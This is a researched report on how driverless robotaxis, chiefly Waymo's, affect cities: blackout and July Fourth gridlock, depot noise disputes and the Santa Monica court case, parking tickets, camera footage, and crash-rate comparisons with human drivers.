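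The two filings give different counts of how often emergency crews had to move a car. Waymo knew of two cases, while San Francisco counted at least four that crews had recorded and thinks there were more. The city's figure is more likely to be right, because Waymo may not learn of every car that a police officer or firefighter moves.

### How much of the gridlock did the cars cause?

SFMTA says it is difficult to separate the effects of stranded robotaxis from those of the power outage. Traffic would have been bad even without Waymo's cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) calls the size of the outage and the number of failed traffic signals the main causes of the gridlock, which is probably correct for the city as a whole. The outage also disrupted some Muni subway stations, according to Smart Cities Dive, so people will have had to look for another way home.

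The individual cases are much firmer evidence, because we can know that a Waymo held up an ambulance without knowing what share of the city's congestion Waymo caused. The same is true of the two fire scenes and the seven Muni vehicles. A car with a driver can also block an ambulance in a blackout, but a firefighter can tell the driver to move.

There is a little evidence about how human drivers coped at the same junctions. A San Francisco resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos crowded the junction outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. Elon Musk said that the outage did not affect Tesla's robotaxis, which had human drivers on board in San Francisco. Neither is a proper comparison, but together they suggest that people could drive through junctions where the traffic lights were out, which fits with Waymo's explanation that its cars were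 waiting for permission.

### Waymo's explanation and its fixes

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked during smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

The size of that spike is hard to work out from the published figures. If all 7,000 crossings took place between noon and the suspension of service, they averaged about 20 a minute, and only some would have led to a request. Seventy assistants who each took a minute per answer could have kept up with that. So the requests must have bunched together, or answers took much longer than a minute, or fewer staff were available. The cause matters because a company can solve bunching by having its cars send fewer requests, while slow answers require more staff or better tools.

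Most of Waymo's changes reduce the number of questions its cars send to remote staff. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars need less confirmation at dead traffic lights. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the March hearing that cars told of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An alert now warns staff when these requests suddenly increase. Waymo also said that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

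These measures should work well against another power cut. In the illustrative queue, they would cut requests from 100 a minute to below 70. They would help less with a problem that nobody has programmed the cars to handle, for which Waymo would need spare staff. The company said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but gave the city's supervisors no numbers. Letting cars cross dark junctions without a human check may also remove some protection, though thousands of crossings without a reported crash suggest that the protection was small.

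At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on staff in the Philippines during a San Francisco emergency. Jain replied that their location had made no difference to the outage. This seems right for the backlog, because messages to and from overseas staff take only about a tenth of a second longer each way, which is negligible when a car has already been waiting for minutes. But overseas staff, who make up half of the workforce, can't move a stopped vehicle, so they would have been less useful to the ambulance crew.

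The city also wanted to send messages about areas to avoid directly to Waymo's software, but Waymo's representative would not commit to that at the hearing. A state law now requires companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds. This would have spared the dispatchers their time on hold, but someone would still have had to move the cars.

### The Fourth of July, 2026

The next big failure in San Francisco, on 4 July 2026, had a different cause. More than 100,000 people came to the northern edge of the city to watch fireworks from the Golden Gate Bridge, and many Waymos got stuck in the traffic around the Presidio, a former army base that is now a park. More than 30 were trapped in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Others stood in a line along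 Edie Road, an important link to one of the park's roundabouts.

Some of the cars ran out of charge while they waited, and Waymo had to tow them. An electric car uses little energy when it stands still, but a robotaxi keeps its computers and sensors running. A Jaguar's battery holds about 90 kilowatt-hours. If the equipment and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, which is a guess, a car that entered the jam with 10 percent charge left would be flat in about three hours. Cars already due at a depot would have been most at risk, because they could not reach it. Remote assistants cannot move a car with a dead battery, and a tow truck has to get through the same traffic to reach it.

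Many people in the area lost phone service that night. If the cars lost their connection too, they could not have signalled for help. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) quotes Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicles, on this danger. He added that even with a working connection, a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Waymo has blamed crowds, congestion and unplanned road closures, so it isn't clear whether the phone network played a part.

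The evidence for this night is much weaker than for the blackout. Waymo declined to say how many of its cars had problems or needed moving. Witnesses gave figures such as 20 or 30, each for only the part of the park they could see. In a letter to the state, the mayor described Waymos immobilised in traffic lanes and Muni shuttles trapped in the gridlock. The mayor also passed on reports, without confirming them, that the manual override for police and firefighters "did not work as designed". If they are true, this failure is more worrying than the number of stuck cars, because the override is the last resort when remote help fails.

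### Crowds, buses and a rival's complaint

Much else went wrong that evening. The bridge closure removed one way out. SFMTA apologised for its own service, saying it could not accommodate 41,000 additional riders (ABC7 San Francisco, *Half-mile bus lines, crippling gridlock*, 2026). Viktoriya Wise, who runs the agency's streets division, said the site was in a corner of the city with less public transport than downtown. Kucera (2026) blames the limited public transport in *Lack of Good Transit is the Real Culprit*.

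One passenger told KQED that her bus moved less than a block in 45 minutes. She blamed drivers who broke traffic rules to get ahead, with no officers there to stop them. A car later sideswiped the bus. In a jam, human drivers can do things that a cautious robotaxi can't, like squeezing past or turning round where they shouldn't. This gets some of them home sooner but can make the jam worse for a bus.

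Uber gave the most specific account of the delays. In an email to the city's supervisors, its head of local policy blamed stalled Waymos for blocking key roads. At 9 p.m., 66 percent of Uber's drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles an hour or less. That was twice as bad as on a busy Saturday the previous October, when an air show drew crowds to the same area (Barmann 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*).

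Uber competes with Waymo for passengers in San Francisco and would benefit if the city restricted Waymo. The speeds are probably accurate, but they show only that traffic was slow, and would be much the same if the crowd had caused the whole slowdown. The timing doesn't support Uber's case either, because it was barely dark at 9 p.m. and the show had almost certainly not ended. According to the mayor's letter, Waymos had brought traffic to a standstill by the end of the show, so some of the gridlock may have come first and trapped them.

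Uber also argues in its email that where a place has few ways in and out, a handful of obstructions can jam the whole network. This is true, and a broken-down Uber would have the same effect on Edie Road. It suggests that where the Waymos stopped mattered more than their number. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things". On the available evidence, they clearly made the night worse, but nobody has shown by how much.

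### Wuhan, Austin and San Francisco in 2023

Baidu's Apollo Go cars, like Waymo's, have stopped together. On the evening of 31 March 2026, they began to stop on roads across Wuhan, some on an expressway. At least 100 cars stopped, a traffic police officer said in a video cited by The Express Tribune (2026). Baidu has more than 1,000 cars in the city, so about a tenth may have been involved. Some passengers waited for hours. There were minor collisions but no injuries, according to Caixin Global (2026).

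Police suspected that a system failure caused the stoppage. If so, the fault was inside the service, whereas the cars in San Francisco were reacting to problems around them. A company can prepare for dead traffic lights or a crowd, and its cars in other cities will keep running normally. But a fault in shared software or a central system could in principle stop cars in every city at once.

This affects how many assistants a company needs. In the blackout, Waymo's assistants worldwide could in principle have turned to San Francisco. With 70 on duty, as in February, there would have been one for every 12 cars in the affected area. A fault across the whole fleet would leave one for every 43. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and keeps the same ratio, it will have about 470 assistants on duty. A power cut in one city should then be easier to handle, unless the fleet there has grown just as fast, but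 a fault that affects every car would be no easier. Roadside crews and tow trucks can't be shared between distant cities.

A single robotaxi can obstruct an emergency response, even without a fault that affects many cars at once. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, KQED reports. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarises a CNN investigation, reports that city leaders said Waymos had obstructed the response. The investigation also found that San Francisco's police often have to deal with stalled robotaxis. Waymo told CNN that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

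San Francisco had similar problems when the fleets were far smaller. In August 2023, then fire chief Jeanine Nicholson said her department had logged 55 cases that year of driverless cars interfering with its work. Waymo then shared the city with Cruise, a General Motors company that has since given up its robotaxi service. That month about ten Cruise cars stopped together in the North Beach district. The company blamed a phone network overloaded by a music festival, the kind of lost connection Koopman warned about in 2026.

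### Are human drivers any better?

Cars with drivers also stop in the road when they run out of petrol, get a flat tyre or have a minor crash, and many drivers block a lane to deliver a parcel. In total, these cars almost certainly block San Francisco's streets for far more hours than robotaxis do, because there are so many more of them.

A useful comparison of robotaxis with human-driven vehicles would measure how long each group blocks a lane per mile driven, but the data don't exist. Waymo has to report stops of two minutes or more to the state, while Uber drivers and delivery companies do not. San Francisco's figures of 42 and six compare robotaxis on two different Saturdays, so they don't show whether Waymo's cars did worse than ordinary ones. The city could make a partial comparison by searching its 311 and 911 records for 20 December for stalled cars with human drivers, but it would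 also need to estimate how many miles each group drove in the affected area.

If robotaxis and ordinary cars blocked lanes for the same number of minutes per mile over a year, the main difference would be when they did so. Ordinary breakdowns would mostly be spread over the year and across the city, and a driver could often push the car to the side. More of the robotaxis' minutes would fall on a few bad evenings, when ambulances and fire engines were already busier than usual. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's fire department received 801 calls, compared with a daily average of 507.

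The city's filing describes a possible earthquake in which gas leaks could start fires and people might have to leave by the few roads still passable. The power cut was mild by comparison. Phone networks could also fail, and cars would then be unable to contact assistants, however many were on duty. Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco area has grown to more than 1,200 cars, so considerably more of them could be on the road during an earthquake than during the power cut.

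## How do robotaxis change neighbourhoods and public space?

Robotaxis also affect people who live near the places where the cars wait, charge and stop for passengers. These effects are mostly small for a city as a whole, but a few households are heavily affected. The best-documented disputes come from San Francisco and the Los Angeles area. Companies can solve some of these problems with new software or a different location, but other problems grow with the number of cars.

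### Where the cars wait

After a drop-off, a company can keep the car moving, leave it at the kerb, or send it to a rented lot or a charging depot. A moving car slightly delays many other road users. A car parked at the kerb delays nobody, but it takes up a parking space and exposes the nearest house to its lights and sounds. A rented lot keeps cars off the street, and the company pays for the land, but the neighbours live beside dozens of cars. A depot also brings chargers, cleaning staff and a steady flow of arrivals, some in the middle of the night.

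Waymo's cars take up few parking spaces in total. The company provided 1.35 million rides in California in June 2026. With 17 minutes between rides, an average of about 530 cars were between passengers at any time. If 58 percent of them were parked, as in Hunter College's study, they filled about 310 spaces across the state, some of them probably in depots. San Francisco alone has more than 250,000 street parking spaces.

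Some people still object on principle. In an opinion piece for Streetsblog San Francisco, Kucera (2026) sees no reason why one of the world's most valuable companies should get free use of streets that residents pay for. Residents have mostly made more practical complaints, about cars that keep returning to the same few places.

### Honking in a San Francisco car park

In the summer of 2024, Waymo rented a lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco, where its cars parked and recharged between rides. On 28 July the cars began honking at one another, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. People in the apartment buildings next door said the noise at night and in the early morning was too loud to sleep through. In ABC7 Chicago's *San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars* (2024), one of them, Randol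 White, described several occasions when the cars seemed to get confused and all honked together.

heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* attributes the honking to a safety feature that made a Waymo sound its horn when another vehicle reversed towards it. This makes sense on a street, where a driver who is backing up may not have seen the car behind. A person who parked in a crowded lot every night would soon have learned not to honk there, but when every car had the same feature, one car manoeuvring out of a space could set off the horns of the cars around it.

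Waymo's engineers updated the software at least twice, but NewsNation reports that the honking continued afterwards. Since the noise came from a single software rule, a correct fix could end it without Waymo moving the lot or parking fewer cars there. It would also prevent the same problem at lots in other cities.

### Waiting on residential streets in Westchester

Westchester is a residential district of Los Angeles next to the city's main airport. In May 2026, Waymos began parking outside the home of Chuck Hudson, who had lived there for 16 years. Hudson told ABC7 Los Angeles that they came six to twelve times a day, sometimes at one or two in the morning (*LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026). Their headlights shone through the windows, and he could hear their reversing alarms in his bedroom. His security camera recorded several Waymos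 competing for the same kerb space.

Another resident, Ruchi Jain, said the cars took spaces on streets where travellers already look for free parking. Signs there forbid airport parking, but the Waymos parked anyway. Stephanie Herrera did not mind the cars, which she said were usually "in and out".

Waymo replied that its cars park between trips to reduce congestion, save energy and reach riders faster, and it cited studies in which waiting on the street reduces empty miles. If twelve cars a day had each driven around for ten minutes at 15 miles an hour instead of stopping outside Hudson's house, they would have added 30 miles of driving a day, spread thinly over many streets. Parking avoided that traffic but brought twelve arrivals and departures a day to Hudson's household, which had no say in it.

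Hudson complained to Waymo and to the local councilmember, Traci Park, which led the company to stop using his block, although its cars still waited on nearby streets. Park then said that Waymo had agreed not to have cars wait anywhere in Westchester, and that the practice broke city law.

Waymo resolved the dispute within weeks, without a court case, just by changing where it told the cars to wait. The cars still have to wait somewhere, and ABC7's report doesn't establish where they went. If Waymo's rule against using the same spot repeatedly was already in force in May, it wasn't working on Hudson's street. An effective rule would limit how much any one household has to put up with, but more households will have an occasional Waymo waiting outside as the fleet grows.

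Cars can also disturb a quiet street by repeatedly turning round there. In October 2021, the San Francisco television station KPIX reported that Waymo test cars, with people at the wheel, kept entering a dead end of 15th Avenue, turning round and leaving. Residents counted as many as 50 on some days. Waymo said the cars were turning back because of signs restricting through traffic on the next street. Cars that share a map can keep repeating such a detour until somebody changes the map.

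### Santa Monica's charging lots

The longest dispute is over two charging lots at 1222 and 1310 Broadway in Santa Monica, a coastal city next to Los Angeles. Santa Monica issued permits for the lots in October 2023. According to Waymo's lawsuit, as described in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*, the permits explicitly allowed 24-hour charging of a driverless fleet. The charging company Voltera runs the lots, and Waymo began using them in November 2024 for cars that serve the whole Los Angeles area.

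Complaints followed within months, and the city's information line received more than 40 from at least 15 people. Neighbours described humming from the cars, clunks as they drove over manhole covers, and staff talking loudly at night. Up to 58 cars charged at each site, and dozens an hour used the alley behind. The reversing alarms were perhaps the worst problem. The city's letter to Waymo described people woken by 12, 24, 40 or even 85 beeps in a row. Residents called the area a "mini-Las Vegas" because of the flashing headlights and tail lights. On the night of 2 November 2025, Waymos filled the whole alley, and attendants needed about 20 minutes to clear them. The city worried that a queue like this could block an emergency vehicle.

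Waymo says that software updates, developed in consultation with federal regulators, cut the noise of the reversing alarms by more than 90 percent. It also put up barriers and plants to block light and sound, stopped vacuuming the cars between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m., and changed how they moved through the lots. Another update in December was meant to turn off the main lights during charging and cut long queues by more than half. Waymo also blamed one resident for about 15 percent of the reported congestion, alleging that this person had obstructed entrances, vandalised cars and harassed staff.

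It isn't clear what the 90 percent figure measures. If it refers to sound energy, the beeps are 10 decibels quieter, which most people hear as roughly half as loud. That may still wake a light sleeper, particularly if there are 40 beeps. If it means that the cars beep a tenth as often, neighbours should notice a larger difference.

Santa Monica's city council voted 6–0 on 18 November 2025 to demand that Waymo's two recharging lots close between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 December the city made ten further demands, including that Waymos stay off streets within half a mile of the lots overnight. Waymo sued the city in mid-December to protect its overnight operations. ABC7 Los Angeles' *City of Santa Monica asking judge to declare 2 Waymo recharging stations* (2026) reports that the city filed its own case on 24 December, asking a judge to declare the lots a public nuisance. Under California law,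 a public nuisance is roughly an activity that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property for a whole neighbourhood or a considerable number of people.

Waymo relied on its permits and on a state law that limits local obstacles to electric vehicle charging unless there is a specific harm to health or safety. It also argued that the city had never cited it for a violation or shown that the lots exceeded noise standards. According to Waymo, the city said in September 2025 that noise complaints had subsided. However, the lots could meet noise standards and still disturb sleep, because many such standards use the average sound over a period, and a series of beeps can wake someone without raising the average very much.

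On 27 July 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips of the Los Angeles County Superior Court granted a preliminary injunction that barred Waymo, until trial, from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations* (Casuso, 2026) quotes the judge's finding that efforts to reduce the noise, lights and traffic had not been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance". The court thought the city would probably win at trial. It also found that residents were being harmed more than the order would harm Waymo, because the company could still offer night rides with cars charged during the day, according to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026).

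Waymo had told the court that overnight charging was essential to keep cars ready across the Los Angeles area. If cars had been arriving evenly around the clock, closing for seven hours and fitting the same number of visits into the other 17 would mean about 41 percent more visits per hour. The neighbours would probably accept that in exchange for sleep, but the order moves part of the nuisance to the daytime unless Waymo finds space elsewhere.

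The ban was in force for less than three weeks. MyNewsLA's *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026) reports that Phillips refused on 7 August to suspend it during Waymo's appeal. City of Santa Monica's *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) notes that the Court of Appeal paused the ban at Waymo's request on 14 August, before seeing the city's written opposition. In September, after seeing both sides' arguments, the court extended the pause until the end of the appeal.

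The September order quoted in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* (Hall, 2026) only suspends the ban on overnight operation at Waymo's Santa Monica lots, although Hall describes the ruling as overturning it. In that order, the appeal court gave no view on whether the lots are a nuisance, and the trial judge's findings still stand. Nearly two years after they opened, the lots are allowed to operate through the night again while the appeal and the trial are pending.

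### What happens when the fleet grows

Software can reduce the noise and light from each visit to a depot, but a larger fleet makes more visits. A Waymo that drives about 150 miles a day needs roughly one charge a day. A fleet of 900 cars, about the size of Waymo's in Los Angeles, would make roughly 900 visits a day, each with an arrival and a departure. If Broadway's two lots were full, with 58 cars each staying about an hour, they would have nearly four arrivals or departures a minute.

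Average noise rises slowly with the number of visits. Doubling the number of equally loud visits adds 3 decibels, and multiplying it by ten adds 10. If Waymo did cut the sound energy of its alarms by 90 percent, the average noise from them would still be lower than before the cut even if visits grew fivefold, as Waymo plans for its national fleet by the end of 2027. People trying to sleep may care more about how often they wake, which could increase even as each alarm gets quieter. Traffic in the alley would still grow in proportion to the number of visits.

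A company could put its depots in industrial districts, where few people live. But with 900 visits a day, each extra mile between a depot and its customers would add 1,800 empty miles a day. Smaller depots spread around a city would shorten these trips and bring fewer cars to each site, but more people would then live next to one.

Santa Monica residents only learned what living near a 24-hour depot was like after the city had approved it. In July 2026 the city council adopted emergency regulations for driverless fleet operations, according to Santa Monica Next's *Council Briefs* (2026). Other cities are dealing with this before depots arrive. In August the council of nearby Culver City considered a 45-day halt on new fleet depots, partly to avoid a dispute like Santa Monica's. The proposal failed because only two members voted for it, while one voted against it, saying it would be bad for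 business, and the mayor abstained, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Council Refuses Moratorium on AV Fleet Facilities* (2026). One member then asked staff to tell residents about any application that came in before the September meeting.

### Parking tickets and blocked lanes

Parking tickets are the best running count of how often robotaxis stop where they shouldn't. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports San Francisco's figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The table lists them alongside approximate fleet sizes.

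| Period | Tickets in San Francisco | Waymo's cars | Tickets per car per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 589 | over 300 | about 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | over 800 in the Bay Area | about 5 |
| 1 January to 19 July 2026 | 4,131 | over 1,200 in the Bay Area | about 6 |

The last column is approximate because fleet sizes changed during each period. It probably understates the rate for cars that drive in San Francisco, since some Bay Area cars work outside the city. For every 10,000 rides that Waymo gave across California, San Francisco wrote about two tickets in 2024, four in 2025 and between four and five in 2026. Most of the rise in this rate therefore came in 2025, and tickets have since increased roughly in line with rides. Waymo says that its software keeps learning from every mile, but these figures show little sign of improvement at the kerb.

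Waymo's most common offence in San Francisco was parking in stands, which are spaces reserved for particular vehicles, such as buses. It accounted for 2,038 of the 8,309 tickets since the start of 2025, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). Other tickets were for obstructing traffic, double parking and blocking bicycle lanes, which forces cyclists into car traffic. In 2024, 124 tickets were for obstructing traffic, according to Dnistran's *Waymo's Robotaxis Racked Up $65,000 In Fines Just In San Francisco* (2025).

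A Waymo spokesman told NewsNation that many of the tickets are written in the few minutes when a passenger gets in or out, and that the cars take the safest action available at that time. On a street with no free kerb, the legal alternative may be to drop someone a block away. Passenger stops don't explain all the tickets, though. Carscoops reports that 138 of the 589 tickets in 2024 were for breaking street-cleaning restrictions, which seems more likely to happen when cars are waiting between rides.

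Three places near the waterfront and in the Financial District accounted for about 15 percent of Waymo's tickets in San Francisco. One address on North Point Street had 577, or about seven a week. Austin has a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Of the 83 tickets in Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026), 64 were for stopping in tow-away zones. Waymo could presumably mark such places on its map as no-stopping areas, and the city could provide a legal loading space nearby if many people want to go there. It is odd that Waymo has received hundreds of tickets at the North Point Street address, since repeated mistakes at one address ought to be among the easier ones for a fleet to fix.

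One possible reason is that the fines are too small to matter. Koopman, the automated-vehicle researcher, told Electrek that the cost of a ticket "is nothing to Waymo". The average fine is about $115. At six tickets per car each year, Waymo pays about $2 a day for each car, or roughly nine cents for each of the car's 22 daily rides. If stopping illegally saves even a minute per ride, that minute is probably worth more than nine cents to the company.

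### Do ride-hailing drivers do better?

Nobody can say with much confidence how often Waymo's cars get parking tickets compared with Uber and Lyft drivers, because those drivers use their own cars and an ordinary ticket doesn't record whether the driver was working. Waymo gets less than 1 percent of the roughly one million parking tickets San Francisco writes each year, but that total includes tickets for all the residents and visitors who overstayed a meter.

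The most useful figure for ride-hailing dates from September 2017, when the *San Francisco Examiner* reported that Uber and Lyft drivers had received about two-thirds of the tickets police wrote downtown over three months for a group of traffic offences, including driving in bus lanes and obstructing bicycle lanes. Human drivers therefore did the same things that Waymo's cars do now. But the figure can't be used to compare their rates fairly, because the drivers' tickets were for traffic offences and Waymo's are mostly for parking.

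Waymos could also get more tickets than Ubers for the same number of illegal stops. A double-parked Uber driver can drive off when they see a parking officer coming, while a Waymo may stay until the passenger is ready and is easy to recognise from a distance. A fairer test would be to film a few busy blocks and count how often, and for how long, each kind of car blocks a lane per pick-up.

### What the cameras record

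A Waymo Jaguar has 29 cameras, along with radar and laser sensors that measure distance. The cameras record people on the pavement who have nothing to do with the ride. Dashboard cameras, which usually face the road ahead, and fixed doorbell cameras also record the street. But a robotaxi fleet covers a large part of a city from many angles, and a single company holds the recordings.

A Waymo would pass an average point on San Francisco's streets roughly 90 times a day, or once every 16 minutes. This assumes that Waymo's 1,200 Bay Area cars each drive 150 miles a day and that half of those miles are in San Francisco, which is a guess. The cars would then drive 90,000 miles a day in a city with about 1,000 miles of streets. They would pass much more often on busy streets and far less often on quiet ones. Someone walking across the city centre is probably on camera several times.

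By 2022, San Francisco police were teaching officers that driverless cars record continuously and could help with investigations, according to a training document published that year by the news site Vice. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that courts in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona, had approved several search warrants for Waymo's footage. In April 2025, 404 Media reported that Los Angeles police had published video from a Waymo while looking for the driver in a hit-and-run. Waymo says that it requires a valid legal request, such as a warrant, before it hands over footage, and that it resists requests that are too broad.

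These cases show that police use the footage, but they are a poor guide to how often. Bloomberg searched court records in only two places, and the cases that became public mostly concern serious crimes, where many people would welcome the evidence. Non-users can be victims of such crimes, including hit-and-runs, and may be glad of the footage.

The companies have said less about how long they keep video of the street, which matters at least as much as the rules for handing it over, because police can't obtain deleted footage. At 90 passes a day, a company that kept everything for a month would hold about 2,700 short recordings of an average point in San Francisco, compared with 90 if it kept everything for a day. Storing all the video from every camera would be expensive, so companies probably keep only selected parts for longer, but passers-by can't tell which parts include them. Better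 siting doesn't help here, and the number of recordings grows with the fleet. A short time limit on storage would help at any fleet size.

### Robotaxis as traffic sensors

The same sensors could be useful to the public. Wang and Feng (2026), in *RoboSense*, propose using robotaxis to monitor traffic. Road detectors measure traffic continuously, but only in one place. Phones and satellite navigation units report only their own car's movements. A robotaxi can measure the speeds and positions of the vehicles within about 60 to 120 metres, so a city would need far fewer robotaxis than cars with phones or navigation units. Wang and Feng cite earlier work in which automated cars could observe more than half of all vehicles while making up less than 10 percent of traffic.

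Two robotaxis driving one behind the other mostly record the same traffic. The proposed system therefore divides each street into sections of about 80 metres and counts a section as observed when a robotaxi is in it. A traffic model estimates conditions in the other sections and predicts future traffic. The system then chooses routes that balance short journeys against observing more sections, and repeats the process as conditions change.

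The researchers tested this in a simulated five-by-five grid of streets, with robotaxis making up 2, 5 or 10 percent of vehicles. Monitoring improved when the routes took coverage into account. With the right balance between the two aims, the robotaxis' average speed also rose, probably because better traffic information led to better routes. If this held in a real city, companies would have their own reason to take part.

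Collecting this data would be harder in a real city. The simulation assumes that a robotaxi gathers complete data on its section of street, but a lorry can block a real car's view. Robotaxis also probably make up less than 2 percent of traffic in nearly every city that has them. Too much emphasis on coverage could send passengers on detours. Sending out empty cars instead would delay no passengers, but it would add to traffic. A car already waiting at the kerb could monitor its own block without driving extra miles, which would give the neighbours something in return for the parking space.

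City transport departments would need only speeds and vehicle counts for this purpose. A robotaxi could calculate those on board and send them without pictures of the people outside. NACTO advises these departments to ask companies for data.

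## Are people outside the cars safer?

Robotaxis may also raise or lower other people's risk of being in a crash. For Waymo's cars on ordinary city streets, the evidence points fairly strongly to a lower risk, including for pedestrians and cyclists. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence for other companies.

### How to compare crash rates

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires the number of crashes and the number of miles driven for each. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. For human drivers, researchers use police crash records and state estimates of traffic.

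Raw crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers aren't comparable, because robotaxi companies report scrapes that most drivers would never report to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. But drivers also fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes, according to a federal estimate. Dividing the police count by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the human crash rate by 47 percent.

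A fair comparison also needs similar roads. Waymo uses human crash data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison for human drivers is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Using crashes per mile for human drivers would therefore make robotaxis look almost twice as bad as they are.

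### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. The table gives the main results, which include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
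|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist involved | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The intervals are this report's own calculations from the counts, and they treat the human benchmark as exact. For pedestrians, seven crashes is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 2.8 to 14.4, far below the benchmark of 93. Across the three groups outside cars, the differences add up to about 180 fewer injury crashes. At the same rate per mile, Waymo's late-November pace of 6 million miles a week would mean about four fewer injury crashes a week.

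Errors in the benchmark could matter more than chance. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in all injury crashes would be 74 percent. The reductions of 95 percent for serious injuries and 82 percent for airbag deployments use no such correction.

San Francisco also strongly affects the overall reduction. Waymo's injury crash rate per million miles is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and only 2.49 in Los Angeles. San Francisco therefore accounts for 30 percent of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected at human rates. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction is about 73 percent.

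The reduction in crashes also varies by type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, sorted crashes into eleven groups, and Waymo updates those results on its page. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are down 96 percent. Rear-end injury crashes are down only 48 percent, and they make up nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars are still in.

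When a robotaxi is in a rear-end crash, it is usually the car that gets hit. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from all the companies and found that, in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. Robotaxis could be causing some of the crashes in which they are hit if they brake more abruptly than people expect. Jang looked for one sign of this, an unusual share of robotaxis already standing still when hit from behind, and didn't find it.

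### An outside check

The most useful independent study is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It covers 2021 to 2024. Researchers read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police about only 22 percent of the crashes.

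Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to the company's own figure.

The study's result for San Francisco is less favourable. It estimated a 35 percent reduction in police-reportable crashes there, compared with Waymo's figure of 90 percent for injury crashes. Both can be right because they cover different outcomes and periods, but the gap is a reason to be careful with the San Francisco benchmark. If that benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes there would still be 80 percent.

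### What the miles show about deaths

*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, January 2026) concluded that we don't know. This is still true for deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it doesn't publish a separate death rate.

An opinion piece in City Journal favourable to robotaxis counts two fatal crashes involving a Waymo in 220 million driverless miles. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so two or three deaths would be normal for that distance. But two crashes are too few to give a precise rate, and the long-run average could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 fatal crashes over the same distance. The record is therefore consistent with a car anywhere from ten times safer than a human driver to twice as dangerous.

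Neither crash suggests that the Waymo was driving badly. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in January 2025 an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human driver hit the line of stopped cars at 98 miles an hour. The person who died was in another car. In the other crash, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider.

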